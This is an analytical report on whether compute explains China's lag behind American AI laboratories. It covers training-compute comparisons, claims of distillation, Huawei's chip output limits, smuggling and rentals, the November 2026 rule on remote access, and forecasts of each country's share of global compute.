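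The seven months in the first row is also Epoch AI's average for the actual lag. The match is this close partly by luck, because the eight-month halving time is uncertain and training compute may not grow at the same rate as the world's stock of chips. Still, we should expect a lag of several months if compute matters a great deal and methods spread quickly, so a small gap between models is weak evidence that compute is unimportant.

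Some of the puzzle remains if Pilz and Khan's ratio is closer to the truth than Parrack's. A tenfold difference between laboratories should produce a lag of at least a year, which is longer than nearly all recent measurements. Each of the usual explanations for a smaller lag makes a prediction that someone could check:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Extra compute brings diminishing returns | Models from the same period differ little in ability even when their training compute differs greatly |
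| Chinese methods are more efficient | Chinese models beat American ones that used the same compute |
| Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs | Chinese models are weakest where American models refuse to answer, and fall behind when access ends |
| China concentrates its compute | The lag follows the compute of the best laboratories, whatever the national totals |
| The tests miss real differences | The lag grows on new, private and harder tests |

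CAISI's results support the last prediction and suggest that much of the apparent parity comes from easy tests. But the seven- and eight-month lags already account for this, at least in part, so easy tests cannot explain why the lag is months rather than two years.

### Diminishing returns and better methods

Epoch AI also estimates how much computation went into training some of these models.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
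|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

xAI's Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3, which came out in the same month, and scored two points higher. That is worth less than two months of progress, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute. These numbers look like strong evidence of diminishing returns.

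Comparisons of models by training compute are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, since the leading American companies no longer publish such details. The figures also leave out the experiments before the final run, which use most research compute. A developer with plenty of chips can use them to find a training method that reduces the compute needed for the final run. A cleaner test would compare models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes, but developers rarely publish such a series for their best models.

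The case for efficiency is clearer. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 19 points above the original GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that Moonshot's K3 uses Attention Residuals, a technique that reportedly makes training about 25 percent more efficient for less than 2 percent more compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, that gain equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress.

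Efficient methods close the gap only if American developers don't use them too. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It did so mainly through careful selection of training data, so Chinese developers are not the only ones with efficient methods. The best evidence for a Chinese advantage in the table is that Qwen3 scored nearly six points higher than OpenAI's GPT-OSS with almost the same compute. But OpenAI gives GPT-OSS away and may have kept its best methods for the models it sells, so this one comparison proves little.

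### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a developer skip much of the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs from American models. It says this, along with smuggled and rented chips, is why Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it benefits if governments believe this. Wang, who doesn't sell a model, also thinks distillation has helped Chinese engineers keep up.

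K3's uneven results fit the claim that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model, and The Decoder sees its poor showing in cybersecurity as support for that claim. American companies put safeguards on their public models to stop them helping with cyberattacks, so a developer copying their answers would collect plenty of good website code but few working exploits. But Moonshot may have just cared more about websites. None of the 35 benchmarks it published for K3 was about cybersecurity, and 24 tested agents or vision.

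According to scaling01, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain this, but so would the advantage followers have in knowing which approaches have already worked. Chinese developers may also have trained their models especially hard on the skills the index measures.

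Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at what happens when a strong American model is not publicly available. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which made large-scale distillation much harder. If Chinese models still reach its level after the usual delay, distillation can't be the main reason they keep up. If they take several months longer than usual, Anthropic's explanation becomes more convincing.

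### Whether China can pool its compute

CSIS wants to measure the rivalry between the US and China mainly by compute, but not by national totals. It thinks the contest depends on whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. It compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country can be safe with far fewer weapons than its rival. CSIS believed China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American one at the time, and could later reach several hundred thousand.

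China has enough raw capacity to roughly match a leading US lab using only half of its compute. Half of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 1.4 million, somewhat less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and probably more than Anthropic had. However, Chinese companies rent about a million of these in data centres abroad. The remaining chips come from several makers and do not work together easily, and their owners need them for paying customers.

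The state has few chips of its own to contribute. CSIS identifies the National Unified Computing Power Network, a 2022 programme that links data centres across China, as the state's most ambitious attempt at pooling. The network's target for 2025 was just over 300 exaflops (300,000 petaflops). At CSIS's rate of 4 petaflops per H100, that equals about 75,000 H100s, less than 3 percent of ChinaTalk's total. To build a large pool, the state would have to take chips from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

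So far China has done nearly the opposite. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American laboratories with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. More teams try more ideas, and open weights let each team build on the others' work. A single national laboratory could train a larger model but would lose some of these advantages.

China already concentrates its compute in a milder way. If the US has 9 times as much compute as China, as Parrack believes, and the leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese one, then the Chinese laboratory's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the American laboratory's share. Some Chinese developers also put most of their chips into training. This concentration probably explains much of why China lags only slightly, but it leaves less compute for serving users.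 CSIS doubts that the approach can work indefinitely, because it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030.

### The case that compute is the main driver

Anthropic argues that compute also produces better methods, because researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips. A laboratory with more chips makes more discoveries, which let it get more out of the same chips. As models take over more of the research, they need chips too. Anthropic concludes that better methods multiply the value of compute but can't replace it.

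It illustrates this with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, rented access and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the US government has done little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by deploying them faster. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheaper models on older chips.

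The range of 12 to 24 months is consistent with the arithmetic above. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter rules would give the United States 11 times as much compute as China. That ratio implies a lag of 13 months if methods spread immediately and 24 months if they don't. But the scenarios change the chip supply, distillation and American exports together, so even if one of them came true, it would not show which change had mattered most. In the second scenario, China gains ground without having the best models or the most chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI leadership depends largely on compute.

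Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as another does research about 1.9 times as fast, because each additional researcher or experiment adds less than the one before. This roughly fits a square-root rule (√3.5 ≈ 1.87), under which ten times as much compute would make research about 3.2 times as fast.

A 1.9-fold advantage in research speed should make the lag grow by almost six months a year, because the Chinese laboratory would need twelve months to make the progress the American one makes in 6.3. Over three years this would add about 17 months to the lag, but Epoch AI's data show no such growth since 2023. Copying may have offset almost the whole advantage, or research speed may have depended less on compute than Parrack thinks. The estimate may also apply only from now on, since Parrack links the advantage to AI doing more of the research itself. In that case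 the lag should start to widen soon.

Chinese executives mostly agree that their main shortage is compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gaps in talent, models and applications all come from compute, according to Rhodium Group. He said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese ones remained in the tens of billions because developers could not train anything so large. Liang is well placed to know, but a founder asking investors for money also has a reason to say that more chips would solve the problem.

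### The case against

Rhodium Group thinks American policy pays too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models. Its August 2026 study divides the AI industry into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and compares China with the G7+, its term for the United States and its main allies. The G7+ dominates semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. Rhodium rates the two sides at parity in AI models, even though American companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025.

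The index turns market-share data into scores from 0 to 4, and its model layer counts adoption as well as performance. Cheap and popular Chinese models therefore score well, and parity doesn't mean that the models are equally good. The same study finds that Chinese models trail American ones, and it calls limited access to compute the most significant constraint on Chinese developers. Rhodium, a research firm, uses its findings to argue that the United States needs an alliance to secure supply chains for robots, vehicles and other devices. That argument is mostly about which parts of AI will be worth leading in the 2030s, and it could hold even if compute decides who makes the best models.

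The study's spending figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that compute explains who leads. American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. If the ratio of compute eventually doubled too, the lag should grow by about four months if methods spread immediately and seven if they don't. But in the British tests, the lag in cybersecurity was shrinking.

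Timing may explain this, since a data centre takes a year or more to build and a model takes months to train. Much of the 2025 spending would then affect only models released in late 2026 or 2027. Wang also says the compute gap is still widening. Wang used to expect China to be better placed in the long run, but over the past year has come to see its weaknesses as daunting, starting with its shortage of chips.

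ARI's *The Weakest Link* makes the broader argument that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. ARI, an American advocacy group, lists energy, data and talent alongside compute and sees Chinese strengths in all three. It uses the argument to press for faster permits, easier immigration and more data sharing with allies. Its figures come from around mid-2025:

| Input | United States | China |
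|---|---|---|
| New doctorates in science and engineering, 2025 | about 40,000 | 77,000 |
| Software engineers, 2023 | 4 million | 7 million |
| Internet users | 316 million | over 1 billion |
| Copyright lawsuits over AI training data | at least 47 | about 5 |

The weakest-link rule, taken literally, strengthens the case that compute is what holds China back. If chips are what Chinese laboratories lack, more graduates and data won't help them until they get more chips. The rule would favour China only if something else, most likely electricity, became the weakest input in the United States. But the rule is too strict, because it assumes that one input can't make up for another. When Moonshot's engineers find a way to train a model with less compute, their talent makes up for missing chips.

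Talent is the strongest rival explanation. A few hundred people produce most of the important ideas, so averages are a poor measure of talent. ARI acknowledges that the United States kept its lead in attracting elite researchers through 2022, but Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has since fallen to its lowest in over a decade, 89 percent below 2017. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. If talent matters most, these trends should narrow the gap between the two countries over the next few years, even if American compute keeps growing faster.

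The effects of talent and compute are hard to separate because access to chips influences where researchers work. Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to American laboratories partly for the pay and partly because they can use far more chips there. Liang told investors much the same, adding that a laboratory that can't run many experiments has fewer chances to train its own researchers. A country could therefore lose its best people because it lacks chips, and the loss would look like a shortage of talent.

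Data is harder to judge. China has more internet users and fewer legal obstacles, but American platforms collect data from users worldwide. Nobody has shown that Chinese language models are better because of their data. The most valuable data for coding agents probably comes from the companies with the most programmers as paying customers, and those companies are American.

### Why compute is hard to separate from money

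Compute and money are so closely correlated that a simple comparison can't separate their effects. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly ten times as much from AI as six leading Chinese companies, and American companies spend ten times as much on data centres. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips, hires better researchers and builds a better model again. Leading can also bring in more compute, because investors give money for chips to companies that already have good models.

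The most informative cases are companies whose rank in compute differs from their rank in model quality. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and has plenty of money, yet in July 2026 its models were behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01. Google uses many of its chips for cloud customers and its other products, but owning chips evidently doesn't guarantee the best model. Anthropic probably had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it led Stanford's leaderboard three months later.

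These cases weaken the idea that more compute always puts a laboratory ahead. They don't show that a laboratory can reach the frontier with very little compute, since all the leading American laboratories have a great deal of it. Reaching the frontier may require a minimum amount of compute, which rises every year. Above that minimum, skill and the choice of what to work on could decide how laboratories rank.

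In 2025, Tencent had the opposite combination, with money for chips that it could not get. If its models fall behind those of poorer Chinese companies with better access to chips, a lack of money can't be the reason.

Export controls offer a better test because they take away chips without directly taking away money. If the November 2026 rule on remote access cut off all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, they would lose 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total. By the formula above, the lag should then grow by two to five months, though the change could take a year to appear in new models. If the lag doesn't grow, either compute matters less than supporters of this explanation believe, or Chinese companies have found a way around the rule.

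If the gap widens, the cause will be unclear, because American companies and officials are also trying to stop distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Comparing Chinese developers with one another would help. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. If they fall behind developers that train in China, losing access to those chips is the likely cause. If all Chinese developers slow down together, losing access to American models' outputs is the better explanation.

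## How to judge whether the gap will last

A country's share of AI compute moves towards its share of new chips. At present it moves quickly, because the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, so some 70 percent of the chips running at the end of a year arrived during it. In general:

next year's share = (this year's share + share of new chips × (growth − 1)) ÷ growth

Suppose a country has 10 percent of the world's compute and gets 5 percent of the new chips. If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, the country's share falls to 6.5 percent. If growth slowed to 1.25-fold, the share would fall only to 9 percent. A forecast therefore depends mostly on who will get future chips.

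Chinese companies get compute by buying Chinese chips, importing American ones under licence, smuggling them, or renting them abroad. It is best to estimate each source separately, because the supply of Chinese chips is limited by what Chinese factories can make, while the US government can stop licensed imports within days.

### What limits Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so its output would be equivalent to 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

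One limit is the manufacturing process. SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's new processors, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. It has to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which is slow and expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead to stay about twofold through 2030.

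Another limit is yield, the fraction of chips that work. One defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If there are 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, a common formula (yield = e^(−defects × area)) gives a yield of 26 percent for dies of 6.65 square centimetres and 45 percent for dies of 4 square centimetres. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about the larger size, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about the smaller size. Huawei probably gave up speed per chip to get more working chips.

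High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million foreign-made stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce its own. The table shows how Huawei still reaches 1.5 million chips. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100, in line with its rated speed, and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C.

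| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

About 44 percent of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output, if it can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

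The drop from 4 percent to 1 percent reflects a change in what is counted, not a fall in Huawei's production. The 2026 figure includes foreign memory and chips like the 950PR, while the 2028 figure leaves them out. Huawei's production with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone grows about eightfold, from 120,000 to 1 million, while Nvidia's total grows about fourfold. Huawei will exceed 1 percent if it keeps making chips with slower memory, although its published plans don't include any.

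More memory alone will not close the gap, because Nvidia is also getting more compute out of each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it has nearly 200 times as much compute overall. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much compute overall.

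The forecast for China is less bleak when it comes to serving users. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory is forecast to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

Rated speed also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. According to a leaked transcript in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder told investors that its roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips.

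An earlier forecast, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), reached much the same result. It put Huawei's output at under 3 percent of Nvidia's, falling to 1 percent by 2027, or 2 percent if Huawei made twice as many chips. McGuire argues for keeping the export controls, but the 2 percent figure already assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expected.

### The case that China will catch up

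In *Escape Velocity*, the technology analyst firm Futurum Group expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors by 2027 or 2028, and for the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory by 2028. It reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew nearly fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. In *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, Tom's Hardware gives $7.5 billion for all of 2025 and expects $12 billion for 2026. The two sources' figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the 2025 sales came in one quarter.

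Huawei is also trying to own the whole supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools, both to use and to copy, and wants to make its own memory and package its own chips. It connects its chips in very large groups to make up for each chip's weakness. A system due in late 2026 links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how well distant chips in such a group work together.

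Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production has grown faster as export controls have tightened, and some people think the controls caused the speedup. The controls do give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, but they also deny it the chipmaking machines and memory it needs to serve those customers. In 2026 Huawei had enough orders but not enough memory to fill them.

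Much of the evidence for a Chinese breakthrough is about independence from foreign chips, not parity with the US in compute. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $58 billion of AI chips at home in 2030, or 86 percent of a $67 billion market, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in just the three months to October 2026, so China could be almost self-sufficient and still have far less compute than the US.

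The strongest reason to expect China to catch up is the growth of its memory production after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies use 18 times as many silicon wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia's output doubled each year after 2028, to about 400 million in 2030, Huawei's would be 3 to 4.5 percent of it. That percentage would be nearly doubling every year, and at that pace Huawei would match Nvidia around 2035. So the American lead would last through this decade even in the optimistic case, but the possibility of such fast growth makes the 2030s hard to forecast.

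### Licensed imports

Permission to sell chips to China is a bad measure of how many arrive, as the recent history of the H200 shows. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026, but the chips still had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

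Forkast reports that in May the US government approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but that the companies were still waiting for Beijing's permission. China had earlier turned away the weaker H20. McGuire considers that a negotiating tactic, though Beijing also had reason to reserve customers for Huawei. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

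Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 H200s. McGuire had warned that Nvidia might sell China three million of them in 2026, which would be more compute than China could make in a year until at least 2028. The actual number was under 3 percent of those three million.

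If the report of 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong is right, most of them were not part of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales. Selling all of them for that amount would mean a price of $4,000 each, which is far too low. Releasing the stock would give China about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei makes in a year.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the compute inside China.

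The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs data is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. At an assumed $35,000 each, that is around 90,000 H100-equivalents, or a seventh of the median estimate. Smugglers could have used other routes for the rest, or the median could be too high. Customs records also differ for innocent reasons, such as two countries classifying the same goods differently, so the mismatch can't prove that any particular shipment was illegal.

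The yearly flow matters more for a forecast than the total. If the 660,000 arrived evenly over the three years after the first chip controls, the flow was 220,000 a year, with a range of about 100,000 to 530,000. Even the top of that range is well below Huawei's output in 2026.

### Megaspeed and the rule on remote access

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of also passing Nvidia chips into China. The Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore opened an inquiry in February 2025 and later found insufficient evidence that the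 company's former head, Alice Huang, had committed a crime, according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Bessent asked publicly whether Nvidia had a culture of compliance with the export rules.

The affair also shows how an analyst can count the same chip twice. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia and someone later smuggles that chip to Shenzhen, the analyst should move it from the rental total to the smuggling total.

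Within days of the resignation, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. The department's export control bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary based elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

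"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a total of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's whole public service in February 2025 ran on more than twice that. Companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because the rule combines the totals for data centres that share work over a network.

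The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some news reports gave 16 November, when the department released the text. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions".

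The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporters report on the shipments, and that it also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The exemption for recommendation systems could matter to ByteDance, which uses AI to choose videos.

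*U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that BIS did not estimate how much capacity the rule would affect. The rule could remove at most the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table starts from the working range for the American lead measured by use.

| Rented compute lost | Chinese total falls by | A lead of 6 to 1 becomes | A lead of 8 to 1 becomes |
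|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9% | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Half | 18% | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| All | 36% | 9.4 | 12.5 |

The loss will probably be only partial, given the exemptions, the licences and the incentive to hide who the customer is. Data centre operators that need no more American chips also have less to fear from future export restrictions. But the rule could affect growth more than it affects today's stock. Chinese companies had been renting the newest Nvidia chips, which they can't buy, and operators that want the next generation will now have to choose their customers carefully. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing at both existing and planned sites in the region.

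The rule may not last in its present form. It is open for comment until January 2027, and the department released it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi Jinping. The rule could become part of a trade deal, as the H200 did. But Congress is pushing for stricter controls, and the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

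### Adding up the four flows

These estimates give a rough total for 2026. The first column of numbers comes from ChinaTalk. The figure for other Chinese designers assumes that they grew as fast as Huawei.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents before 2026 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 701,000 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 260,000 |
| Licensed imports | 463,000 | 80,000 |
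| Smuggling | 452,000 | 220,000 |
| Rentals abroad | 1,026,000 | unknown |
| Total | 2,846,000 | 1,440,000, plus any new rentals |

If rentals stayed the same, Chinese companies would have about 4.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 50 percent more than a year earlier. The world total would rise from 20 million to 43 million from Nvidia's output alone, or to 66 million at its usual 3.3-fold annual growth. China's share by use would fall from 14 percent to between 6 and 10 percent. If Chinese companies then lost all their rentals, their share would be 5 to 8 percent.

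New rentals before the November rule probably make the first of these ranges too low. But keeping China's share at 14 percent would take between 1.7 and 5 million H100-equivalents of new rentals in one year, when the whole stock of rented chips had been 1 million.

US policy could narrow the gap faster than anything China builds. Selling China three million H200s would have tripled the compute it added in 2026 and brought its share of the world total to between 11 and 17 percent.

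### What could slow the United States

The largest American companies are spending nearly all the cash their businesses generate and borrowing more. Their suppliers expect this to continue. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. At a gross margin of about 75 percent, Nvidia spends about $29 billion a quarter to make what it sells, so those commitments would cover more than three years of production at current volumes. Nvidia evidently plans to grow substantially, and a loss of confidence among lenders would hurt it badly.

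Memory and packaging are scarce for American companies too. Packaging joins processors and memory into one chip, and TSMC does most of Nvidia's packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia gets 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, but notes that Nvidia is still reducing the memory in its next flagship chip because of high costs and short supply. Nvidia's densest new racks have reportedly been delayed to 2028. These shortages slow the growth of American compute but don't give China more chips, so on their own they would slow the gap's growth without closing it.

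Electricity is a more serious limit. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031, when just under 70 percent of it, or about 255 gigawatts, will be American. US power stations produce roughly 500 gigawatts on average, so AI would need the equivalent of half the country's present output within five years. Even where there are enough power stations, a new site may have to wait for a grid connection, which is why Europe 2031 describes disused industrial sites that already have one as valuable.

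Better chips can make up for part of the electricity shortage. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. If that held for ordinary use, a company with no new electricity could still multiply its compute by replacing old chips.

American companies can also build abroad. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. These would lower the American share of compute measured by location, but would not change the share measured by ownership where American companies own the chips. Under the November rule, American companies can build in Malaysia or Brazil without the new licences that local rivals need. But Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the Gulf.

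Dependence on Taiwan is the largest risk to the supply of American chips, since TSMC makes nearly all of them there. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American one to a semiconductor supply shock. That figure covers all chips, including those in cars and phones, so it doesn't mean China would lose more AI compute.

Suppose the United States has 8 units of compute and China has 1, and a blockade stops all production in Taiwan while existing chips keep running. If Chinese factories add 0.4 units a year and American companies add nothing, the US lead falls from 8 to 1 to 5.7 to 1 after one year and 4.4 to 1 after two. The United States would still be well ahead, but it would have lost the growth that most forecasts depend on.

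### Electricity and spending in China

China generates an average of over 1,100 gigawatts of electricity, more than twice as much as the United States. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have about 55 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, which is 5 percent of that average. China therefore has enough electricity to run inefficient chips if its companies can get enough of them, and Huawei's approach of linking thousands of weak chips makes more sense there than in the United States.

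Chinese companies plan to spend far less than American ones. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned an average of over $160 billion each for 2026. ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't have to publish its plans. According to McGuire, Goldman Sachs expected in late 2025 that spending by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu would stay roughly flat, and that the American lead in data-centre investment would grow from seven times to nine times by 2027.

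Rhodium Group's later forecast of $139 billion for 2026, double the year before, is far more optimistic. The two forecasts cover different groups of companies, and Goldman Sachs also made its forecast before anyone knew whether more chips would be available. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, 15 percent of Rhodium's total. The rest has to go on buildings, power, networks and foreign chips. If Chinese companies can't get the foreign chips, some of that money will go unspent or pay for data centres that are partly empty.

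### Why the forecasts differ

Bessent expects the United States to have 80 percent of global computing power by 2028 and China 15 percent. Europe 2031 forecasts just under 70 percent for the United States and about 15 percent for China by 2031. The American lead over China is similar in both forecasts, at 5.3 to 1 in Bessent's and 4.6 to 1 in Europe 2031's. They differ mainly on the rest of the world, for which Bessent leaves 5 percent, while Europe 2031 forecasts about 5 percent for Europe alone and 11 percent for other countries.

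Bessent gave no method, according to IANS. Europe 2031 bases its European figure on a list of announced projects and takes its Chinese figure from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. It also measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's computing power because Chinese-owned chips are less efficient. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | United States | China | Ratio |
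|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031's forecast, in gigawatts | 69% | 15% | 4.6 to 1 |
| The rest of the world gets 5% | 80% | 15% | 5.3 to 1 |
| Europe triples its share to 15% | 60% | 13.5% | 4.4 to 1 |
| China installs half as much | 75% | 8% | 9 to 1 |
| Count rated speed, with today's difference in efficiency | 76% | 7% | 11 to 1 |
| Count rated speed, and the difference in efficiency doubles | 78% | 3% | 23 to 1 |

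The US share of global compute depends most on how much the rest of the world builds, while the US lead over China depends most on how much computing China gets from each gigawatt. The efficiency gap between American and Chinese chips is likely to grow, because Nvidia is moving to better manufacturing processes while Huawei plans to get most of its gains by putting more silicon into each chip, which uses more power.

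A 15 percent share for China also depends on its memory makers expanding about as fast as optimists hope, or on Washington letting it buy or rent a great many foreign chips. At the start of 2026, Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents, which used some 3.5 gigawatts. At the same rate, 55 gigawatts would power about 16 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make that many in a single year. At the rate expected for 2028 with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would need about 16 years. If chips become more efficient, it would take more H100-equivalents to fill 55 gigawatts.
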